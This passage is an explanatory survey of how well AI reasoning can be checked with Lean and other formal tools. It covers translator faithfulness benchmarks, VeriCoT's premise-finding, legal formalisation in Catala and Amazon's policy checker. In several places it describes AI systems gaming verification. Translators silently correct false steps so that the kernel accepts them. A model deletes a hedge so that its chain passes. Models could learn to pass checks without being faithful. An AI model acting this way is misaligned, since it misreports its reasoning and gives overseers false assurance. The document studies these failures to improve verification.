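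Silent correction is more dangerous than error induction, which only causes a false alarm. Lean can expose both if someone already knows whether the written step is valid. For example, if Lean proves the translation of a false step, the translation must be wrong, and nobody has to read it to find out. This test doesn't detect semantic drift. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would pass, even though it discarded the steps' content.

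### Planting errors in correct steps

To get test steps whose validity was known, Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 solutions from ProcessBench that human experts had found free of errors. GPT-5.2 split them into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one used. After the researchers removed sentences that only define something, 12,784 steps remained. GPT-5.2 then made a false version of each step by introducing a minimal but plausible mistake, such as dropping a coefficient or shifting a bound.

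The results depend on the altered steps being false. Three language models labelled 97.8% of them false. Four people then labelled a sample of 219 steps and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9%. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the step true and the person labelled it false, so probably fewer than 2.2% of the altered steps are still true. Leaving out the doubtful steps changed no system's main score by more than 0.01.

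Eight systems translated both versions of every step. Four were small models specialised in formalisation, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun), and four were general-purpose models (Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). A 7-billion-parameter prover then had two attempts to prove each translation and two to prove its negation.

Cornish and colleagues combine the failures into one number, the unfaithfulness lower bound:

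UFLB = FNR/2 + FPR/2 + AFFR

- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refuted. It measures error induction.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of altered steps whose translation the prover proved. It measures silent correction.
- AFFR, the autoformalisation failure rate, is the share of all steps, original and altered, for which the system produced no usable Lean.

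FNR and FPR are halved because each covers only half of the inputs. Suppose a system's rates are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.08. Its UFLB is 0.025 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.255, so it failed on at least 25.5% of its inputs. The true failure rate may be higher, because the formula does not count semantic drift and the prover misses some statements it could in principle have settled.

A translator with a low UFLB isn't necessarily suitable for checking steps. A second system with rates of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15 would have a worse UFLB, 0.30, but would let through only a third as many false steps. When a translator produces no usable Lean, the step stays unresolved.

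### The best specialised translator corrected the most errors

Goedel had the best UFLB of the four specialised systems, followed by StepFun, with Kimina and Herald further behind. It also had the lowest rate of error induction, and it was the only one to produce usable Lean for more than 90% of steps on each of the three harder datasets (MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). But on those three datasets it had the highest rate of silent correction. All four systems had high rates of silent correction on GSM8K, the grade-school set.

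This pattern comes partly from how the rates are calculated. They are shares of all steps, including those a system failed to translate, so a system that often produces no usable Lean has fewer chances to correct an error. But the general-purpose models show that a system can produce reliable output without frequently correcting errors. All four silently corrected fewer errors than the specialised systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a better UFLB than Goedel on every dataset.

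To see whether the results depended on GPT-5.2's choice of errors, Cornish and colleagues retested the specialised systems with errors made by fixed rules, such as changing the last number in a step or swapping an operator. The ranking stayed the same. The table shows the change in the silent correction rate, in percentage points.

| System | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
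| Goedel | +2.0 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
| StepFun | +2.0 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| Kimina | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Herald | −1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

They suggest that the cruder errors were easier for Goedel to detect and therefore to correct. Some of the increase also occurs because the rules occasionally leave a step true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", and a good translator should then produce a provable statement.

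### How changing a type makes a false claim provable

Sometimes a translator corrects a false step while formalizing it. One altered step claimed that 2 × 54 = 118, but StepFun wrote a theorem with the correct product, 108. In other cases, the false claim becomes provable even though the translator doesn't correct it.

In one problem, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5. It follows that 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45, but the altered step gave 51. Kimina translated it as follows, apart from the theorem's name:

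```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. Since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, no natural number satisfies the assumption `h`. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean can prove that the answer is 51, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Kimina correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step, which had 45.

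In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) describe four main kinds of mistranslation: swapped quantifiers, missing assumptions, conclusions that are too general, and silent changes of type. They describe silent changes of type as the hardest to detect from the form of a statement. They report that 19% of a leading system's translations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

The general-purpose models made such mistakes too. One altered step equated 1/(n² + 5n + 4) with 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)). Qwen Plus declared n a natural number, so Lean rounded both fractions down to 0 and the equation held. Another step gave the length of a line segment as 12 instead of 13, and GPT-5.2 reduced it to the statement 12 = 12. Another altered step gave a customer's change as the amount paid *plus* the cost, and Claude Opus 4.7 listed that equation as an assumption and then stated it again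 as the conclusion.

A checker could catch some of these mistranslations with simple tests. It could reject a theorem whose conclusion is also one of its assumptions, or have the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, which would catch Kimina's translation. Neither test would catch Qwen's rounded fractions or StepFun's corrected product.

### Why training encourages silent correction

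Suppose developers train a translator mostly on correct mathematics and reward output that Lean accepts. A literal translator and one that writes the nearest true statement will usually earn the same reward, but any mistakes in the training text favour the second. If 2% of the statements are false, the second translator can still earn the reward on those statements, which the literal one loses.

Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a likely side effect of this kind of training, and point out that such correction may even help someone who only wants to prove theorems. But they compared four finished systems without varying the training, so they haven't shown that the training caused the difference.

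The general-purpose models' lower rates don't settle the question either. These models are much larger than the specialised ones, and their prompt included the instruction "Do NOT correct the user's mathematical statements" and an example in which the translation of a false sum, 5,000 + 4,000 + 8,000 = 14,365, kept the error. The instruction, the size or the training could each explain part of the gap. The results do show that a language model can preserve most planted errors when asked to, and newer models may well do better.

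These experiments don't show how the same models would behave after being rewarded for provable translations. The planted errors also didn't come from a reasoner that had learned which mistakes a translator tends to fix.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models that write both the axioms and the proof choose axioms to make the proof easier. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to write their own axioms in Lean. They found no evidence that the models systematically chose axioms this way. This is reassuring about these two models, but the experiment did not train them to get proofs accepted.

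### A false proof that became a true one

In the polynomial example from Bastounis and colleagues, a current model, GPT-6 Astra, made the same kind of repair. In its written proof, the model wrongly factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are non-negative, which is also false when x is less than 1. Its Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

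The user had asked for Lean code that compiled, but no faithful translation of the written proof could have compiled. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop: the model uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. If the written proof is wrong, the loop can end only after the code has departed from that proof.

Testing the factorisation as a separate step would expose the error:

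```
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ,
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

The symbol `¬` means "not", so this proves that the factorisation is wrong. The proof assumes that the two sides are equal for every real x, then sets x to 0. This makes the left side 1 and the right side −1, and the command `norm_num` finds the contradiction. A step checker could then identify the line that failed, provided that the translator had copied the false factors. If the translator had corrected them, the step would have passed.

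A mismatch doesn't prove that the written argument is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues also submitted a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began by changing to a more convenient basis. GPT-6 Astra left out the change of basis and returned a shorter proof, which was also correct.

### A mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations contains a subtler example. One lemma solves an equation on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The written lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution using bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs bounds on *m* + 5 derivatives, so it proves less than the written lemma.

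The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it bounds an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers, *k*, differently. In the paper, four extra derivatives make the terms shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴, and solving the equation loses one power, leaving 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions, the sum is finite for any power above 2, so the paper's count looks right. The Lean proof uses a general result that sums 1/|*k*|⁴ instead, so it needs the additional derivative to make up for the lost power.

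The theorem is still proved, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who used the written lemma in another problem, believing that Lean had checked it, would be relying on an estimate that the code does not contain.

Models can help find such mismatches. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about this lemma, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes. Finding the lemma in a long paper without that hint would have been harder, and the researchers still had to check the answer by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

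### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no translator can be faithful in every case. Their argument starts with a textbook that contains an infinite numbered list of polynomial equations. For each equation, the textbook defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which no natural-number values of the other unknowns solve the equation. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and includes the identity (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

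The remark is simple algebra, but it refers to something only if *N*, the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution, exists. Some equations have no such *N*. For example, *x* + *y* = *n* always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark in such cases, so the translator has to find out whether *N* exists.

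The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. Deciding whether an equation has a solution for one particular *n* can be just as hard, because a program that searches for a solution stops only if there is one. Suppose a device could answer that question for any given *n*. A translator could use it to check *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on for an *N* with no solution, but if every *n* had a solution, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when the equation has at least nine unknowns besides *n*, no algorithm can always decide whether such an *N* exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

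Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition produces still harder versions, without limit. This is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

The proof assumes a translator that must answer correctly for every equation in the list. It doesn't cover a translator that may reply "I don't know", which could still be useful, just as a prover can be useful without settling every statement. The result also depends on how the translator handles *N*, the number that may not exist. If it translated the remark as "*N* exists, and the equation holds for it", it wouldn't need to know whether *N* exists. The prover would have to prove that it does, and if it couldn't, the step would stay unresolved, which is safe.

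Lean's functions always return a value, and the one for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation of the textbook example therefore sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts a statement about a number that was never properly defined in the textbook. Lean also treats 1/0 as 0, so a step that divides by zero can pass in the same way.

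Most ambiguity in ordinary text is of a different kind, which computation can't resolve. Whether "total" in a firm's rules includes tax, for example, depends on what the firm meant. So although the theorem rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, developers can infer very little from it about how often a translator will fail on invoices or school algebra. They need measurements like those from FaithformBench to estimate that.

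### Making translators keep the errors

Cornish and colleagues suggest training translators on false steps as well as true ones. A developer could reward a provable translation of a true step and a refutable translation of a false one. But the translator could also earn this reward by guessing whether the step is true, then writing 0 = 0 for true or 0 = 1 for false. It would then be acting as a learned verifier, and readers would see its guesses presented as kernel-checked results. The reward therefore also needs to test whether the translation preserves the step's meaning.

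A developer could also have a model translate the Lean back into English for the reader to compare with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this only reverses the problem, since someone must then establish that the new translation is faithful. Translating back can also hide a mistake. For example, Kimina's theorem might be translated as "let x be a number with 3ˣ = 5", which wouldn't show that the type had changed.

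Proving the negation of a step, as in the polynomial example, cannot expose an error that the translator has silently corrected, because the corrected statement is true and its negation has no proof. The prover may also refute a correct step because the translation is wrong. In one problem, a, b and c were the roots of x³ + 3x − 1, and the step correctly used a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. Herald's translation kept abc = 1 as the only condition on a, b and c, and the prover refuted that statement with the values 1, −1 and −1.

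In ProofFlow's best configuration, which also tries negations, Cabral and colleagues attribute failures on 38.9% of 1,737 steps to the translation, 5.6% to the prover and 2.2% to the written statement. The translation figure depends on a language model's judgment of which translations were unfaithful.

A checker could also apply FaithformBench's method to a step of unknown validity by planting an error in the step and translating both versions. If Lean proved both, at least one translation would almost certainly be wrong, and the checker could leave the step unresolved. This would double the translation and proving work, and it would miss cases where the translator corrected an error already in the step but not the planted one.

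Mohammad and Sheikh propose deriving test statements from the English, then checking which of them the formal statement implies and which imply it. Kimina's theorem should fail this check, because its assumptions imply that 0 = 1 and the English ones don't. But if a language model derives the test statements, the reader has to trust that model.

### Asking another model to compare the two

FaithSieve explicitly relies on a language model to judge whether the formal statement matches the step. Before FaithSieve tries to prove a translated step, the model scores how well the assumptions match the text (*P*), how well the conclusion matches (*C*), and how well the statement as a whole preserves details such as the direction of an implication (*H*). The combined score is √(*P* × *C*) × *H*. If the assumptions match perfectly but the conclusion gets 0.25, and *H* is 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 0.8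 = 0.4. FaithSieve revises translations that score too low, and reports the step as inconclusive if the revisions don't help.

When Wang and colleagues loosened or removed this filter, FaithSieve's accuracy on olympiad-style proofs fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% that GPT-5.4 achieved without Lean. Using Lean results from unfiltered translations therefore did not improve accuracy.

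But the filter itself is weak. Two experts reviewed 135 translated statements without seeing its verdicts:

| Experts' judgement | Filter accepted | Filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

About 85% of the statements were faithful before filtering, and the share rose only slightly, to 89%, among the statements the filter accepted. The filter accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements (65%), though with so few examples the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The 13 included statements with extra assumptions, weakened conclusions or no real content, and these kinds of changes can make a false step provable.

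Suppose a translator silently corrects 30% of false steps, as in the earlier illustration, and a filter passes 65% of those corrections. The kernel then accepts 19.5% of false steps. A learned verifier that read the English directly and missed 10% of false steps would do better, even without a kernel. If the translator corrected only 5% of false steps, the kernel would accept about 3% of them. Improving the translator therefore matters more than adding a filter of this quality.

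The trusted base now includes the learned model that compares the statements. This model only has to decide whether two statements mean the same thing, which is a narrower task than judging mathematics, but a reasoner or translator trained against it could still learn what it overlooks. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on AI systems for this comparison. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalised, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues examined the book and judged that none of them were accurate.

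Errors can also disappear before the translation into Lean starts. FaithSieve first has a model split each proof into smaller steps, with instructions not to repair anything. Experts audited 50 of these rewritten proofs and found that the original proof's first mistake survived in 43. A filter that compares the Lean statement only with the rewritten step can't detect that a mistake was lost in the rewriting.

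Some steps can be checked without judging what they mean. FaithSieve sends purely numerical claims to a small program that calculates both sides, which refutes 1² + 2² = 7 without using Lean. If such a program read the equation directly from the reasoner's text instead of from a model's copy, it would reject 8,500 × 1.2 = 9,850 every time. Such a program can't check claims that contain a variable or a word such as "invoice".

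## Premises that a proof checker cannot establish

Even with a perfect translation, a proof checker would not detect the error in argument (b), which applied the £10,000 limit to the price before tax and so concluded that one signature was needed instead of two. The checker cannot verify that the firm's actual rule counts the tax.

A proof checker can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. This limit is easy to overlook in mathematics, where people settle most of the premises in advance. Nearly every theorem in Lean rests on the same three axioms, so a reader who accepts those can accept the whole of Mathlib. An argument about an invoice, a tax bill or a drug has its own premises, such as a company rule, a date or a laboratory finding, and these need support from outside the proof.

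Formalisation at least lists the premises so that a reader can look them up. Some newer systems also try to find missing premises automatically or tie them to a source.

### How VeriCoT looks for missing premises

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check chains of thought about logic puzzles, medicine and tax law. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, including "for all" and "there exists". The solver Z3 then compares the step with the premises and steps already accepted. What happens next depends on the result:

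- If the accepted statements contradict the step, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
- If they entail the step, VeriCoT accepts it.
- If they do neither, the language model looks for supporting premises in the question, in any documents supplied with it, or in common sense. VeriCoT discards candidates that contradict the accepted statements. If the remaining ones make the step follow, it accepts both the step and the premises. Otherwise it reports the step as ungrounded.

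A step can also fail because the model can't express it in the logic. A chain passes only if every step does.

None of this shows that the added premises are true. Feng and colleagues point out that "the sky is purple" could be added as a premise, so they use a language model to judge whether a document supports each premise attributed to it and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. This judge is a learned verifier, with the usual weaknesses. The solver, Z3, also has to be trusted, because it is a large program and no small kernel rechecks its answers.

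### Does Charlie qualify for benefits?

In the paper's main example, a document grants benefits to any child who is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and the chain of thought has four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob. The model finds this in the question.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow yet, because nothing connects birth years with ages. The model adds a common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and 2023 − 2005 is 18.
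3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it entails this narrower one.
4. Charlie qualifies. This follows from the first three steps.

Under the printed formulas, VeriCoT would not have reported a contradiction if the second step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", although Feng and colleagues say it would. The premise implies only that Charlie is at most 18, and a ten-year-old is both at most 18 and at most 15. The false step isn't entailed by the premise, but it is consistent with it. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

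A contradicted step fails at once, while an unsupported one goes to a language model, which is asked to support it. The model could supply the premise that Charlie was no older than 15 in 2023, which would also pass the test for contradictions. The chain would still reach the correct answer, since a 15-year-old living with a parent qualifies too.

### What VeriCoT's pass rates show

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles with invented facts and rules; BioASQ, biomedical questions that come with research abstracts; and SARA, questions about US tax law. The last row of the table follows from the other three.

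| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains accepted | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among accepted chains | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers among rejected chains | 61% | 80% | 79% |

The paper calls the second row precision. It measures only whether final answers were right, not how often the accepted premises were true. A chain that put Charlie's age at "at most 15" would count as a success if it still reached the right answer.

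On ProofWriter, acceptance is a strong sign that the answer is right. The puzzles suit the method because each one contains all the facts and rules needed to solve it. The evidence is weakest on BioASQ and SARA, the two sets that resemble real work. On BioASQ, accepted chains were right only about four percentage points more often than rejected ones. Since only about 86 of the 340 chains passed, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The gap on SARA is about eight points, but it rests on roughly 56 accepted chains.

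Most acceptances also depended on premises the model had added. In a version of VeriCoT that didn't generate premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%.

### The risk of convenient premises

A system that looks for premises to support a step can always find one, because every step follows from itself. Testing for contradictions rules out very little. If the step is "one signature is enough", a model looking for support could produce argument (b) by suggesting that the £10,000 limit applies before tax. This premise is plausible, contradicts nothing on the invoice and makes the step follow.

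In one of the paper's tax examples, Alice paid Bob $3,200 for farm work, and the question is whether section 3306(c)(1), which concerns agricultural labour, applies. The model added the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour, and labelled it common sense. But the premise is an interpretation of a statute, which common sense can't confirm.

Another step in that chain included a warning that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT couldn't translate "might", so the step failed. When asked to revise its reasoning, the model deleted the warning, and the new chain passed. The new argument would seem more certain to a reader, though the model had found no new evidence.

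A subtler problem appears in a biomedical example about whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The first chain failed because its premises limited the pores to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and the drugs in question were heavier. The revised chain passed, but it kept this limit. It also assumed that macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons and that they can pass through one type of these pores. If such a pore exists, as the last step claims, these statements together imply that there are no macromolecules. Z3 accepted the chain because the absence of macromolecules is logically possible.

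Revision using only the solver's feedback made many more chains pass, raising the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but accuracy over all questions changed by less than two points on each set. Revision may have improved the reasoning in some chains with right answers, but the results would look much the same if the model had mainly learned to write steps that pass.

The judge offers limited protection. On SARA, it approved 83.9% of the common-sense premises. If a chain needed four such premises, and each independently had an 83.9% chance of being acceptable, all four would be acceptable only about half the time. The true share of acceptable premises could be higher or lower, because the judge is a model and can make mistakes.

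A stricter system could limit where premises come from. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) had models choose supporting premises from a fixed collection and found that they sometimes made premises up. A simple program can detect this by looking up each premise in the collection, but it can't check common-sense premises this way. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) sets out a rule that rejects any axiom not stated in the supplied sentences, "however true it is in the world". This would keep an invented tax rule out of the invoice argument, but it would also reject the harmless premise about Charlie's age until somebody added it to the supplied text.

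### Writing the rules down in advance

If people formalise the rules before any question arrives, a model can't adjust them to suit its conclusion. It only has to supply the facts of the case. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests this approach on 100 SARA cases that ask for a person's tax bill. The formal rules were in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Answers had to be correct to the nearest dollar.

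| What GPT-5 did | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Translated both the rules and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translated only the facts, using rules formalised by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 |

In the last row, GPT-5 also saw translations of the five most similar cases, so the formal rules may not fully account for the result. With the formal rules, the remaining wrong answers came from errors in translating the facts. A developer can reduce such wrong answers by requiring two methods to agree. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same figure by direct calculation and by this method, it gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones, but left 53 cases unanswered.

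The test can't reveal mistakes in the formal rules, because the correct answers were calculated from those same rules. SARA's statutes were also edited to remove the ambiguity that often makes real tax law hard to formalise.

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose extending this approach to law in general. A language model would translate statutes into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for legislation. A Catala rule has a default result and a list of exceptions. If one exception applies, it replaces the default, but if several apply, the program reports a conflict that a person has to resolve. Writing statutes in Catala has already exposed a bug in the software that calculated French family benefits.

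Their simplest example is a deadline under German law. Suppose a one-month period starts with an event on 31 January 2026. There is no 31 February, so the period would end on 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March. A program can calculate this correctly every time, provided somebody has correctly established the date of the event.

The proposed kernel would also prove general properties, for example that the final deadline is never earlier than the date before any weekend adjustment. But a program that left out the weekend rule would satisfy this property, because the two dates would be equal. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this gap between a law and its formal version. They would narrow it with worked examples from legal commentaries, automatically generated tests, and review by lawyers who read the code beside the statute.

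Heydari and Leowald are too confident about using the kernel to train the translator. They argue that a model can't game the reward, because the kernel never rewards anything it can't certify. But the kernel certifies that a program is well formed and passes its tests, not that it states the law. A translator could learn to write programs that pass the available tests and are wrong elsewhere. The proposal adds a check that translates the program back into English, but that translation also depends on a model. They have not yet compared their design with other legal AI systems.

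### Facts that come from a recorded query

Formal rules still need facts to work from. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a system that takes facts from a table and records how it got them. When the language model requests a value, an ordinary program looks it up and adds the result to a Lean proof as an axiom. The model can't add such axioms itself.

Finding "alabama" in a particular cell of a table does not by itself establish that Alabama has the highest rate of HIV infection. A proof also needs rules that connect table entries to claims about the world. Ren calls these rules lifts. Language models prepare them for each table in advance, with some human supervision. If no lift leads from the recorded values to the claim, the system has no proof and gives no verified answer.

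EG-VAR correctly answered all 120 unambiguous questions in a test about tables, starting from formal versions of the questions prepared in advance. Its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 114 right with the same tools but no kernel, and 107 with the table alone. When the model had to write the formal versions itself, EG-VAR answered 84.2% correctly, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong because of a mistranslation. Most of the rest were ambiguous questions or cases in which the system gave no verified answer.

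Ren also altered some tables to contradict what models already know. One gave the height of Mont Blanc as 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa's 4,634. With tools but no kernel, Sonnet followed these subtly altered tables in 18 of 20 cases, while EG-VAR followed them in all 20. A firm wants this behaviour when its own records are more reliable than the model's memory. But the kernel will also accept a proof of the false claim that Monte Rosa is higher than Mont Blanc. A recorded query establishes only what the table contains, so the reader still has to trust whoever filled it in.

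In the invoice example, a query could establish that the accounts list a price of £8,500 and a total of £10,200. A lift would then have to connect one of those columns with the word "total" in the firm's rule. If it used the wrong column, the kernel would certify argument (b), along with a record of where the figure came from.

EG-VAR also grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative, and no conclusion can have a higher grade than its weakest premise. This would prevent a chain from starting with a guess and ending with a "verified" conclusion.

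### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon sells a related service, Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a document such as an insurance policy, and the service turns it into formal rules and compares a chatbot's answers with them. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. It has also advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy".

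Independent evidence is scarce. *The cure?* (2025), by tecRacer, a consultancy that works with Amazon's cloud, tests the service on a handful of questions about an imaginary firm that insures people against zombies and vampires. In one run, the service confirmed that basic insurance would not cover a client with 51 zombies. In another, it returned the same exchange as too ambiguous to translate. tecRacer describes the inputs as identical, but the printed questions differ slightly ("plans to hold" and "plans to held"). The change was at least in the safe direction, since the service went from giving a verdict to giving none.

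The example also has a problem that tecRacer doesn't mention. The policy limits cover to 50 zombies *per incident*, but the question was about how many zombies the client planned to keep. The formal rule contains only a variable called `zombieCount`, which doesn't distinguish between the two numbers. A test this small can't confirm or refute the 99% figure.

Since June 2026, the service has also been able to revise its formal rules automatically. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), customers write tests in ordinary language, and the system works out the changes needed to pass them. The revised rules can still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Suppose the firm tests that a £5,000 invoice needs one signature and a £12,000 invoice needs two, with both prices before tax. Both tests pass whether the £10,000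 limit applies before or after tax. With tax at 20%, only an invoice between about £8,333 and £10,000 before tax would reveal the difference.

Each of these approaches replaces trust in the reasoner's premises with trust in something else:

| Approach | What the reader has to trust, besides the solver or kernel |
|---|---|
| VeriCoT (Feng and colleagues) | The model that translates steps and adds premises, the model that judges them, and the documents |
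| Rules formalised by hand (Jurayj and colleagues) | The people who formalised the rules, and the model that translates the facts |
| Rules formalised by a model (Heydari and Leowald) | The tests and reviewers that check the formal rules, and whoever supplies the facts |
| Recorded queries (Ren) | The table, the lookup program, the lifts, and the formal version of the question |
| Amazon's service (AWS) | The automatically written rules, the customer's tests, and the translation of each answer |

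Hand-written rules and lifts are the easiest premises to trust because one review covers many uses. A premise that a model invents for a single chain goes unreviewed unless the reader checks it.

### Vague terms

Some premises are hard to support even with good sources because their terms are vague. Whether a bankrupt firm sold a car "voluntarily", for instance, depends partly on how courts use the word. In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) studied a Dutch law that lets an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed a bankrupt firm's creditors. With help from two legal experts, they wrote the law's structure in Catala. They left the vague terms as true-or-false inputs, which language models filled in based on earlier judgments.

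Three models each reached the court's verdict in six or seven of ten cases. They were good at deciding whether a transaction was voluntary, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.89, but bad at deciding whether the parties knew that creditors would lose out, with scores of 0.10 to 0.25. (F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases it found, and 1 is perfect.) Ten cases is a very small sample. Most came from a journal that selects legally interesting cases, so the models would probably do better on routine ones.

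The formal part still caught an error. The law presumes such knowledge for certain transactions in the year before a bankruptcy. One model applied this presumption to a 2005 transaction, although the bankruptcy was in 2009. The Catala program compared the dates and rejected the presumption, but the model's written explanation contained the mistake.

Heydari and Leowald expect vagueness to shrink as courts decide more cases. If a court has ruled that a moped counts as a vehicle because it endangers pedestrians, a later court has to treat an equally dangerous scooter the same way. But relying on precedent can fail, as one of their own examples shows. A US appeals court held that a dredge was not a vessel because of an earlier decision that a similar construction platform was not one. The Supreme Court then reversed the ruling, so a checker that contained the earlier precedent would have certified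 the answer that the Court rejected.

### Probability and causation

Suppose a chain of thought includes the claim that two signatories together miss only 1% of fraudulent invoices because each misses 10%. A proof checker can verify that 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. It can also reject the conclusion if the argument omits the assumption that the signatories' mistakes are independent. But it cannot establish that the assumption is true, which requires evidence about how people sign invoices, such as whether the second signatory usually trusts the first.

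Ordinary logic also handles uncertain steps badly. If a checker treats ten independent claims as true, and each is 95% likely, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are true. A careful formalisation has to include the probabilities in the statements themselves.

Causal claims need a comparison with something that didn't happen. To decide whether a transaction harmed creditors, Dutch courts compare what the creditors can recover with what they would most likely have recovered without it. A program can check the subtraction given both amounts, but the second amount is hypothetical, so no record contains it. A kernel could show that this amount follows from stated assumptions, such as that the firm would otherwise have kept a car and sold it at its market price, but not that the assumptions are right.

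### Forecasts

A chain of thought might argue that a supplier with £90,000 in the bank, losing £10,000 a month, will run out of money in nine months. The division is right, and a recorded query could confirm both figures. But the argument also assumes that the losses will continue at the same rate and that nobody will lend the supplier money, and nobody can look up those premises because they are about the future.

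A checker can require an argument to state the premises that the checker cannot establish. It can also reject forecasts that contradict each other, such as a 70% chance of insolvency within six months and a 50% chance within a year. It cannot establish whether 70% was a sensible estimate, because judging that requires the forecaster's record over many predictions.

The Dutch law also depends on a forecast. The parties count as knowing about the harm if, at the time of the transaction, bankruptcy and a shortfall were foreseeable "with a reasonable degree of probability". In one case that Boven and colleagues studied, all three models found this knowledge unproven, but the court treated it as established because the other side had not disputed it sufficiently. That premise came from how the parties argued the case and was hard to infer from the description the models received.

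### Interpretation of texts

If the firm's rule allows one signature for invoices "up to £10,000" without mentioning tax, argument (b) may be a reasonable reading. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) offers a way to act safely without choosing between readings. The method is to look for two formulas, one that implies the statement and one that the statement implies.

On either reading of the rule, one signature is enough if the total *with* tax is at most £10,000, and not enough if the price *before* tax is above £10,000. The £8,500 invoice falls between these cases, so a cautious program would require a second signature or refer it to a person. For text in ordinary language, a language model decides which formulas guarantee the statement, so the method is safe only if the model never accepts a formula that does not guarantee it.

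Whether a legal precedent applies is more open to disagreement. In one Dutch case, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 cited the same earlier judgment to support opposite conclusions about whether a payment had harmed creditors. Gemini applied the judgment by analogy, while GPT-5.5 distinguished the new case from it, and the court reached the same result as GPT-5.5. A program can check that a cited judgment exists, that a quotation is accurate and that no higher court has overturned the judgment, but it can't prove that two cases are alike in the respects that matter.

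### Value judgements

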